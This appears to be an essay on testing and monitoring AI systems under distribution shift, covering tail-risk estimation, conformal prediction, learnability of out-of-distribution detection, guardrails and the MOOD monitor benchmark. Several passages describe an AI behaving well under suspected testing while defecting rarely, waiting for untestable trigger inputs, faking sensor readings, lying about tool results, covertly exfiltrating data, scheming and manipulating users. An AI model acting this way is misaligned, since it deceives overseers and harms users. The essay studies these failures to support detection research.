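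Some results on real images are also encouraging. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post about these results, describes networks trained on deliberately altered pictures. Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes chosen to fool such networks also altered what people reported seeing after viewing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. This suggests that the networks' boundaries had moved closer to human ones. A commenter on the post objected that developers who train this way must first decide which alterations an attacker may make, so they again have to specify something in advance.

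### Failures too rare to sample

Searching for errors works if a person can recognise one and has some way to move towards it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for a method that doesn't require finding a bad input. In its example, an AI assistant suggests engineering plans, and a second program, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if a plan would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. The method would estimate the probability of a 1 when the inputs come from a given distribution. If that probability is one in a trillion, a billion samples will almost certainly contain no catastrophic plans.

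The researchers propose using the structure of the network to estimate how often the detector outputs 1. Suppose it does so only when 20 separate features of a plan are all extreme, and each feature is extreme in one plan out of 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling plans. But if a single cause makes all 20 extreme at once, the probability is 1/100. The estimate therefore depends on how well the relationships between the features have been analyzed, and it isn't a proven bound.

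One version of the method treats the numbers inside the network as draws from a bell curve:

1. Describe the inputs by their averages and by how they vary together.
2. Calculate the bell curve that best matches the first layer's outputs.
3. Repeat this for each layer up to the last.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

The centre considers this framework fundamentally flawed and gives the example of a network whose first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer recalculates the function and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but by then the method no longer has a record of where the first answer came from, so it treats the answers as two separate coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match. In the experiments up to that point, the method had also failed to beat importance sampling, in which researchers draw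 suspicious inputs more often than they normally occur and then correct for the extra draws.

Deliberate misbehaviour makes testing harder still. A system with bad aims could behave well whenever it suspected a test. It could also act on its aims at random, so rarely that testers would be unlikely to notice. If it misbehaved in one use in a million, 10,000 tests would have a 1% chance of catching it, and a billion uses would include about 1,000 cases. An accurate estimate of small probabilities would expose this random strategy, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

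The estimate still depends on the distribution that researchers choose. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a system might wait for a particular input that it expects to meet in the world but that its testers can't construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Adding noise to the training data would broaden the distribution but would be very unlikely to produce that solution. The center hopes the estimate will eventually account for everything the system knows about its future inputs.

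### Ninety per cent on average

Another approach is to accept that the model will make mistakes and attach a measured margin of error to each answer. Conformal prediction does this for any model. Suppose a program predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A hospital tests the program on 99 patients who were not in the training data and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. It then gives every new patient a range, which is the prediction plus or minus the 90th error on the list. If the new patient comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking once it is added, so the true result has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the range.

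This is a proven guarantee that needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the distribution, which makes it much more useful than a vacuous ceiling. But the 90%, known as the conformal coverage, is an average over everyone who might come through the door. It could be 95% for nine-tenths of the patients and 45% for the remaining tenth:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a method with 95% coverage overall is never right for patients under 25. A patient would much rather have a guarantee that holds for people exactly like her. Earlier researchers had proved that such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, unless the ranges are infinitely wide on average. This is because the data never rule out a sudden change in the distribution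 at her exact combination of age, symptoms and history.

Barber and colleagues therefore ask for a weaker guarantee, which is 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99% coverage overall. The ranges then miss at most 1% of patients, and even if all those patients belong to a single tenth of the population, the ranges miss only 10% of that tenth. However, this makes the ranges much wider for everybody. The researchers prove that no method can do essentially better, so the weaker guarantee is not much easier to achieve than the original one.

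The hospital can do better if it names the groups in advance, for example men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. It can then rank the errors separately in each group, and 90% coverage requires at least nine patients per group. An alternative is to guarantee coverage among patients similar to the new one, without listing groups. This can work when a few numbers describe each patient. But for images of 256 by 256 pixels, with similarity measured pixel by pixel, the impossibility result applies again whenever the hospital has fewer than about 32,800 images and assumes no more than conformal prediction does. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later attempts to avoid these results, one of which obtains an approximate guarantee by assuming that the errors follow a particular kind of distribution.

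The ranking argument also works for detectors. A hospital can score 99 ordinary chest X-rays for strangeness and flag any new image that scores higher than the 95th-lowest of those scores. The chance of flagging a new ordinary X-ray is then at most 5%, no matter what the score measures or how well. This limits the average false-positive rate, but it doesn't limit the share of illegal inputs that the detector misses, because none of the 99 images was illegal.

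## Whether detection can be learned from normal data alone

The hospital's 99 ordinary chest X-rays put a limit on false alarms, but not on how many illegal images the detector would miss. Theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which a better method, or a few million more ordinary X-rays, can limit the misses too. In most of this work, an input counts as illegal, or abnormal, if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution.

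Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, state the problem like this:

1. A learner receives n labelled examples from a normal distribution with K classes, such as K diagnoses. It sees no abnormal examples.
2. It produces a rule that puts every possible input either in one of the K classes or in an extra class, "abnormal".
3. The test inputs are a mixture. A share α of them comes from an abnormal distribution that the learner has never seen, and the rest are normal.
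4. The rule pays for its mistakes on both kinds.

If every mistake costs 1, the rule's risk is

risk = (1 − α) × e_in + α × e_out,

where e_in is its error rate on normal inputs and e_out is the share of abnormal inputs it accepts.

A domain consists of a normal distribution, an abnormal distribution and a value of α. Detection is learnable for a given collection of domains and a given type of rule if a single learning method, with enough examples, can bring its expected risk in every domain as close as desired to the lowest risk that a rule of that type could achieve there. For any chosen degree of closeness, the same number of examples must be enough in every domain. Because the standard is relative, a learner can meet it even in a domain where the best rule of that type does badly.

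### Two worlds with the same training data

A small example shows why this is hard. There is only one normal class, so the rule either accepts or rejects each input. A region R of the input space holds 10% of the normal inputs, and half of the test inputs are abnormal. In world one, all the abnormal inputs fall in R, mixed with the normal ones. In world two, they all fall outside R, in a place where normal inputs never occur and the rule already rejects everything.

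| | Risk in world one | Risk in world two |
|---|---|---|
| Reject R | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accept R | 0.5 | 0 |

Rejecting R means rejecting a tenth of the normal inputs. Half of all inputs are normal, so this adds 0.05 to the error rate in both worlds. Accepting R means accepting every abnormal input in world one, but it causes no errors in world two. It is therefore better to reject R in world one and accept it in world two, but the training data are the same in both worlds because they contain only normal inputs.

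The learner could compromise by rejecting a fraction q of R. It then does worse than the best rule by 0.45 × (1 − q) in world one and by 0.05 × q in world two. Both shortfalls are 0.045 at q = 0.9. So every learner falls short by at least 0.045 in at least one world, and more training examples don't help.

In the hospital example, R might be the set of chest X-rays with a certain faint shadow that appears, harmlessly, in one in ten ordinary patients. A new disease that produces the same shadow would put the hospital in world one. The hospital could not learn from last year's patients whether such a disease is coming.

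### What Fang and colleagues proved

Even a learner that knew it was in world one, and so knew where the abnormal inputs were, could fail if it didn't know α, the fraction of test inputs that are abnormal. Accepting R gives a risk of α and rejecting it gives a risk of 0.1 × (1 − α), so accepting is better when α is below 1/11. The lowest achievable risk therefore rises linearly with α up to 1/11 and then falls linearly. The learner has to choose a rule before it sees any test inputs, and the risk of a fixed rule is a single straight line in α, so no fixed rule can achieve the lowest risk at every α.

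Fang and colleagues turned this into a general condition. When α can take any value, detection is learnable only if the lowest achievable risk is a linear function of α. They prove that this condition fails if normal and abnormal inputs overlap, one available rule makes no mistakes on normal inputs, and another, such as one that rejects everything, makes none on abnormal inputs. No method therefore works across all possible domains, unless the available rules leave no real choice between accepting and rejecting.

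One could object that overlap is an unfair test, since nobody can separate two things that look identical. Fang and colleagues therefore also consider the collection of all domains without overlap. Detection is still not learnable there if three things are true:

- for every possible input, at least one available rule would reject it;
- the set of rules has a finite VC dimension;
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept.

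The second condition is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works, by stopping the learner from fitting noise. Here it also makes the rules too simple to trace every possible border between normal and abnormal data.

For fully connected neural networks, and for detectors that compare a network's score with a threshold, some network can learn detection in all the domains without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, so detection is formally learnable in the hospital's case.

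The result is of little help in practice. If there are finitely many inputs and the normal and abnormal ones don't overlap, a learner can succeed by memorising. It accepts only the images it has seen, so it never accepts an abnormal one, and it rarely rejects a normal one once it has seen nearly all of them. With 1,000 equally likely normal images, about 3,000 examples would leave 5% of them unseen. But there are so many possible chest X-rays that this learner would keep rejecting every new patient's image.

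The same paper shows that, with one normal class and finitely many inputs, detection can be learned only if the set of available rules includes almost every possible rule. Fang and colleagues take this as a reason to use large models. The theorem gives some support to the view that capability helps, because it requires a model that can represent any border between normal and other inputs. It does not show whether a large model will pick the right border from realistic amounts of data.

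AUC doesn't depend on α or on a threshold, and in the two-world example it avoids the problem. A detector can rank R as more suspicious than other normal inputs but less suspicious than regions with no normal inputs, and this ranking is the best possible in both worlds. The problem returns if we add a third world, in which all the abnormal inputs fall in a different region that also holds 10% of the normal ones. Whichever of the two regions the detector ranks as more suspicious, its AUC will be at least 0.05 below the best possible in world one or world three. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove impossibility theorems for AUC that parallel the earlier ones. The condition for neural networks is again that the number of possible inputs is finite.

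If only finitely many normal distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each normal distribution has a rule that is nearly the best both on normal inputs and on every abnormal distribution that might come with it. Region R fails this test because the best rule for normal inputs accepts R, while the best rule for world one's abnormal inputs rejects it. With a suitable set of rules, detection is also learnable when a clear distance separates normal and abnormal inputs, as it roughly does for pictures of handwritten digits and textures. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

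### Letting the amount of data vary

Detectors often work reasonably well on benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the many impossibility theorems. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) suspected that the definition of learnability explained part of this mismatch. Fang and colleagues require a single number of examples to be enough in every domain, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. They compare it with a weaker, non-uniform version in which the learner may collect as many normal examples as it needs. That number doesn't have to be known in advance, but the learner must eventually stop with a rule nearly as good as the best one. They also let the learner know α.

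| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known width separates them | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known size limit |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known size limit |
| No overlap, and the normal region has no dents | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
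| The same, and the normal inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The easiest case to follow is the gap, where every abnormal input is more than a distance τ from every normal one. The learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept any input that falls inside a ball. No abnormal input does, so the only possible errors are false alarms, and the learner can measure how often they occur on fresh normal inputs. It stops collecting training examples once nearly all the fresh inputs fall inside a ball.

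Smoothness can help in a similar way when no gap separates normal from abnormal inputs. If the density of abnormal inputs can't change abruptly, few of them can lie very close to a normal input, so a learner that accepts small balls around normal examples will accept few abnormal inputs. If instead the density of normal inputs changes smoothly, they must become rare before the abnormal region begins, so the learner can accept only the places where they are common. This matters because Fang and colleagues had left open whether theory could be useful for abnormal inputs that closely resemble normal ones.

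A convex region (one without dents) contains every point between any two of its points, so the learner can safely accept everything between its training examples. But a learner that accepts only those points can still reject almost every new normal input. Suppose nearly all the normal inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc. Joining any finite number of them gives a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so almost every new normal input falls outside it. The condition in the last row of the table rules out distributions like this one, which concentrate on an edge.

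Even with unlimited normal examples, a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable. In one construction, the best rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and normal examples never reveal which number to leave out. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no method can get its expected risk below α(1 − α) in every domain without overlap, where α is the share of inputs that are abnormal. When half of the inputs are abnormal, this bound is 0.25, compared with a risk of 0.5 for a rule that accepts everything. The set of rules in their construction has a VC dimension of only 1, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect rule exists.

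Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data happen to have convenient properties such as gaps. This is plausible for cats and knees. But the learner needs to know τ beforehand, and it can't learn from normal data how close abnormal inputs might come to normal ones.

The inputs can also have too many dimensions for the balls to fill. If each of 20 measurements spans ten gap-widths, there are roughly 10²⁰ cells to fill. A network that compresses images into a few meaningful features would reduce this number, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that a gap often appears in the internal values of a suitably trained network. Learning such features is probably the best way for a capable model to improve detection. Whether the gap also exists for a disease that nobody has seen depends on which features the network learned.

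### Seeing the new inputs without their labels

In the two-world example, a hundred unlabelled test inputs would almost certainly be enough to tell the worlds apart. In world one, 55% of test inputs fall in R, because R contains all of the abnormal inputs and a tenth of the normal ones. In world two, only 5% do.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) built a guarantee on this idea in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their learner gets labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from a second, which can be arbitrary. It may decline to classify some inputs. The aim is now to avoid wrong answers, so accepting an unfamiliar input is not a failure if the learner classifies it correctly. Earlier theory had no such guarantee, even for the simplest rules.

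One of those simple rules is an interval, which labels a number positive if it lies between two unknown limits. If some training examples are positive, the learner can safely label everything between the lowest and highest of them positive, and everything beyond the nearest negative on either side negative. It abstains on the two stretches in between, so it makes no mistakes. If all the training examples are negative, the positive interval must lie within one of the gaps between them. The learner then abstains on any gap that contains more than k test inputs and labels everything else negative, so it makes at most k mistakes.

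For more complicated rules, the researchers describe an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the test inputs that remain.

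This works because the correct rule agrees with all the training labels. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, so the search would have continued. When the search ends, h is therefore wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining test inputs, even though none of them were labelled. Because Rejectron never abstains on a training example, it will seldom abstain on new inputs that resemble the training examples.

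With n labelled and n unlabelled examples and a set of classifiers of VC dimension d, the theorem says that, with probability 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from P, and on Q it gives wrong answers to at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals (d = 2) with δ = 0.05, ε* is about 13% with 10,000 examples of each kind and about 1.5% with a million of each. For a set of classifiers with a VC dimension of a million, reducing ε* to 10% would take about 20 billion examples of each kind. Like other worst-case bounds, the theorem needs very large samples to give a useful guarantee for large networks.

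The theorem can't limit how often the learner abstains on the new distribution Q, because abstaining on everything may be the only safe course if Q has nothing in common with P. It does cover deliberate attacks. A spammer who finds one image that fools a filter can send it a million times, and a detector that judges each image separately will fail every time. Rejectron examines the whole batch, where many near-identical images are suspicious. In small experiments with handwritten letters, the simplest version of a related algorithm mostly rejected repeated errors of this kind, or capital letters when the training set had only lower-case ones.

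A hospital could use this method at the end of each day. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from before 2019, which contained no cases of COVID-19. A cluster of unusual scans could have drawn attention to a new disease, if only in hindsight, but the first patient would have received a result before any cluster appeared. The method also assumes that the correct label for a given image never changes. The researchers warn against using it where abstentions would fall mostly on one group of people, such as people with darker skin when the system was trained on lighter-skinned faces.

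In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) study learners that use unlabelled inputs from a new distribution either to reject that distribution as a whole or to return a classifier. The learner must meet two conditions, each with high probability. Any classifier it returns must have small error on the new distribution, and it must not reject when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. A learner that rejects at the slightest change can therefore meet the definition, even if its classifier would have had small error.

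One of their tests compares the moments of the old and new inputs, meaning averages, variances, correlations and similar higher-order quantities. If the moments match closely enough, certain simple functions that do well on the old inputs must also do well on the new ones. The test is fast for several basic kinds of rule when the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve.

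For other kinds, the extra guarantee makes learning take much longer. Learning a convex region in d dimensions ordinarily takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d, but with the guarantee it grows at least like 2 to a power proportional to d. At d = 100, ignoring constants, the increase is from about a thousand steps to 10³⁰. If no single rule fits both the old labels and the new ones, the guarantee also weakens by an amount that no test on unlabelled inputs can remove.

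### Abstaining often, and asking

A learner also doesn't need a batch of new inputs if it can say "I don't know" often enough and then see the answer. In "knows what it knows" learning, inputs arrive one at a time in any order, even an adversarial one. The learner must either answer correctly or abstain, and after abstaining it sees the correct answer.

If a learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct, an easy strategy is to answer only when all the remaining candidates agree and to abstain otherwise. After each abstention, the learner receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one candidate. It never makes a mistake and abstains at most 999 times, however strange the inputs are.

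If there are infinitely many candidate rules, the abstentions may never end. Suppose the rule is a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1. After any number of examples, there is still a gap between the highest input known to be below the cut-off and the lowest known to be above it. The next input can always fall in that gap, where the learner has to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues note that intervals are impossible to learn in this setting, although their own learner handles them easily because it receives the test inputs together.

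The guarantee in Plaut's theorem about an agent with a mentor similarly depends on the agent asking for help. In the two-world example, the learner needs very few requests if it asks about R. An input from R is abnormal 10 times out of 11 in world one and never in world two, so if a mentor labels two inputs from R, the chance that both are normal in world one is less than 1%. But without information from the test inputs or the mentor, the learner has no reason to single out R from any other tenth of its normal inputs.

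### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, get a guarantee in another way, by assuming that the true theory of how the world works is on a list of candidate theories. They imagine a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates these probabilities as data come in.

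The researchers compare the list to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could be wrong, but adopting the highest estimate of harm from any member will never underestimate the danger. Taken literally, this rule would block nearly every action, since some theory will predict harm from almost any of them, so the guardrail excludes theories that have become too implausible.

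It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction c of the total up to and including it. Here is an invented example with three theories:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% |
| B | 0.08 | 20% |
| C | 0.02 | 90% |

Averaging over A, B and C gives a 4.3% chance of harm. With c = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and uses an estimate of 20%. With c = 0.01, it also keeps C and uses an estimate of 90%.

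By the theorem, if the true theory started with prior probability p and c is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm. This is because the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If p is 10% and δ is 5%, c has to be below 0.005, which is small enough to keep theory C on the list and block the action.

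This guarantee holds however much the data distribution changes, as long as the true theory on the list describes the change. In that respect it is much stronger than a test score or a generalisation bound.

The guardrail can be too cautious, though. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. When c was small, the machine rarely exploded, but the guardrail refused almost every pull. When c was close to 1, the guardrail rarely refused and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, which comes with no such guarantee. The researchers list the excess caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

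The forum note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the theorem's central assumption is circular. To use the theorem, someone has to know that the list contains a theory that correctly describes the world wherever harm is at stake. For a system that might encounter anything, checking this means checking that its picture of the world is adequate, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the theorem. The note adds that when the assumption fails, the bound gives no guarantee at all, rather than a gradually weaker one. It doesn't accuse the researchers of hiding these limits, and it calls the result a useful first step.

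The objection seems right about open-ended systems. If no theory on the list includes the new disease, all of them may predict that a patient is in no danger, and the highest estimate will be as wrong as the average. Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the probabilities will still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory can be badly wrong about one rare kind of harm. The assumption is much easier to defend for a narrow system, such as a machine with a known set of possible faults.

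Rejectron makes the same kind of assumption, that the correct rule is among the classifiers it searches, but its guarantee weakens gradually when the assumption fails. If the best available classifier has an error rate of η on both distributions, the errors and abstentions grow roughly in proportion to √η. With η at 1%, they are around 10%, which is much worse but still meaningful.

### Checking how an answer came about

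Bengio and colleagues also mention two theories that data can't distinguish. A certain signal means that harm has occurred under one theory, and that the system has recorded harm under the other. Their predictions differ only if something tampers with the record.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied the same problem in terms of the model's internal calculations. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and picks actions that lead to good-looking readings. The readings normally look good because things are good, but they would also look good if the system had faked them. ARC hopes that the model's calculations differ between the two cases, so that a detector could learn the usual mechanism from normal data and flag any answer that arises in another way. The detector would test the calculation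 for illegality instead of the input, so an X-ray from a new scanner could be unfamiliar and still pass if the model reads it in the usual way.

Two different mechanisms may not always leave a difference that anyone can find efficiently. ARC's hardest example is Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a random whole number a smaller than n and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails. A few numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a without being prime. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, but the test gives the same result.

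Better tests can tell the two apart, so the example doesn't prove that detection is impossible. But mathematicians used Fermat's test for a long time before they had an efficient one without this flaw, and a training procedure could also find the weaker test and miss the stronger one. ARC has no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that are known to be indistinguishable in practice. Still, it estimates only about a 20% chance that some general theorem is both true and strong enough to rule out faked readings.

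*The Moonrise Problem*, a forum post, sketches what a proof about unforeseen inputs might look like. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Officers judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Proving that the software met its specification would not have helped, because engineers who forgot the moon when writing the program would have left it out of the specification too.

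The post assumes, without trying to prove it, that a future model will predict raw data (radar, satellite images, news reports) well, even in situations unlike its training. Such a model presumably has an internal variable that tracks whether a nuclear exchange has begun. The aim is to find that variable and prove two things about it. The first is that it belongs to a real pattern, one that any better model would have to agree with wherever the pattern has predicted correctly so far. The second is that many different systems, ideally including human brains, would represent the variable separately from everything else. The warning system could then rely on the variable even if nobody had listed moonrises in advance.

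Nobody has proved either property for a system like this, and the post lists both as things to prove. It also assumes much of what is in dispute, since a model that predicts well in every new situation already handles a moonrise correctly. But good predictions don't show which internal variable means "nuclear exchange", or whether that variable will still mean the same thing next year, and the two proofs would have to settle both questions.

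The author acknowledges that one gap would remain, because a human concept can itself stop working. For example, the distinction between cars and trucks would break down if manufacturers began to sell every kind of vehicle in between. The author thinks the system could in principle detect that the old pattern no longer fits and call a person.

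## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

If capable models can detect unfamiliar inputs themselves, detection should improve as models become more capable. Most experiments test separate detectors, but these use the same kinds of signal that a model would need to monitor itself. Researchers usually train a model on one dataset, then test how well a detector can tell whether a new example comes from that dataset or a different one. An input therefore counts as unfamiliar because it comes from a different dataset.

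### Four signals

Confidence is the easiest signal to read. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A detector can flag any input whose highest probability is low. The conversion loses information, because scores of 10, 9 and 8 give the same probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that detectors tended to do better with the raw scores.

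A common signal for language models is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise per word fragment, in bits. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely fragments each time.

The network's internal values are another source. Engineers often measure how far they are from normal with the Mahalanobis distance D:

D(x)² = (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ)

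Here e(x) is the list of internal values for input x, usually from the last layer before the answer, and μ is the average list over the training data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to differences from the average in directions where the training data vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated values have standard deviations of 10 and 1, an input 10 units from average on only the first has a distance of 1, while an input 10 units from average on only the second has a distance of 10. For a classifier, engineers compute the distance to each label's average and keep the smallest.

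Developers can also compare the predictions of several networks, or of several versions of one network. If two networks both give a picture a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog, both predictions treat the picture as ambiguous. If one gives a cat a 100% chance and the other gives a dog a 100% chance, their average prediction is the same, but the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the networks. To separate the two cases, researchers take the entropy of the average prediction (a measure of how spread out it is) and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

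Averaging the predictions of many versions of a network can make it much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah trained networks on 500 images of handwritten digits and tested them on characters from 50 alphabets. The entropy of an ordinary network's predictions gave an AUC of 0.15, so the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar characters than about the digits. The AUC rose to 0.99 when they averaged the predictions of 500 versions of a network that had learned a range of values for each weight.

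The advantage shrinks as the training set grows. Li and colleagues explain that with enough data the versions come to agree everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in training. In their experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse, until it was about as poor as with a single network.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong pictures

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. It tested three kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would therefore have flagged the animals and vehicles before the house numbers. Likelihood had looked like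 the safest signal because a generative model learns how probable a whole image is, while a classifier learns only what separates its labels.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with other pairs of datasets. Models trained on images of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on celebrities' faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) also reported the effect and proposed combining likelihoods with a measure of disagreement between several generative models.

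A model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to its training images partly because of the averages and variances of the data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model treats each number as an independent draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the training images fit this description exactly. A second set of images has the same average but half the variance. Each number x lowers an image's log-likelihood by x²/2, so the training images lose 1,536 on average and the unfamiliar images lose 768. A typical unfamiliar image is therefore about e⁷⁶⁸ times as likely under the model as a typical training image, even though the model fits its training data perfectly.

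A detector could still separate the two sets by flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nearly all the training images lie about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the average image, while the images in the other set lie about 39 units away. Researchers call the region containing nearly all the training data the typical set. Li and colleagues accept that typicality is closer to what people want from a detector, but they note that it has several definitions and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

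They also see a more basic problem with likelihood. Whether an input is abnormal depends on how probable it is among abnormal inputs compared with normal ones, and a model of normal data gives only the second probability. In their example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal values follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal values has an AUC of about 0.86, because it also assigns low likelihood to values far below 0. A badly wrong model, whose curve is centred far below 0, has an AUC of 0.92, because it assigns lower likelihood to higher values. But if the abnormal values were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUC would be 0.08.

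Experiments by Li and colleagues on real images weaken the premise that a more accurate model of what is normal makes a better detector of unfamiliar inputs. They fitted bell curves to a network's internal values for a large collection of photographs, then gradually made the fit worse, and detection improved at every step. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, also failed badly as a detector.

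### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of detectors that rely on classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's internal values for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes the two. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUC of 0.54.

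Larger networks had the same problem to a lesser degree. Across 14 of them, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These detectors can also reject familiar images that are ambiguous, because a photograph containing several objects can lower a network's confidence as much as an unfamiliar image does.

Li and colleagues estimated how well unfamiliar images could be detected from a network's internal values by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors in normal use don't have such labels. The classifier's AUC improved slowly with bigger networks and broader training. For the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, the AUC was still more than 0.05 short of perfect on a hard set of unfamiliar photographs. Li and colleagues call this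 shortfall irreducible, which goes a little too far, since a more flexible classifier might do better.

Ordinary detectors fell further short, mostly because they gave weight to internal values that didn't matter. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in the internal values to keep, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen to improve detection on one unfamiliar dataset made it worse on others. So a capable network may well have learned features that distinguish an unfamiliar image, but the detector has no way to select the right ones.

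Developers can help a model detect unfamiliar inputs by adding examples of them to the training set. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images. Its detection mostly improved, but its accuracy fell by over 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures. This kind of training could therefore do more harm than good for a hospital that needs its classifier to work on images from a new scanner.

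Li and colleagues recommend that developers first decide whether they want a model to cope with a change or to report it, and that detectors directly estimate how likely an input is to come from another distribution. Estimating this directly is a better approach, but the theorems about learning from normal data alone limit how accurate any estimate can be.

### Seven failures left out of training

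Language models are a harder test for this criticism because their training covers much more than a few labels. It is also harder to find inputs that are unfamiliar to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models, which label conversations safe or unsafe, on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

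The guard models learned from 85,164 labelled conversations. To make these, the researchers took prompts from an existing dataset and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model then scored the harm. The training set leaves out seven kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks, in which a user gets the assistant to break its rules;
- lying about tools, for example by reporting success after an error;
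- using tools secretly, such as emailing a user's data to someone else while answering a question about prime numbers;
- writing insecure code;
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning contains a hidden harmful plan;
- extreme flattery;
- trying to control the user.

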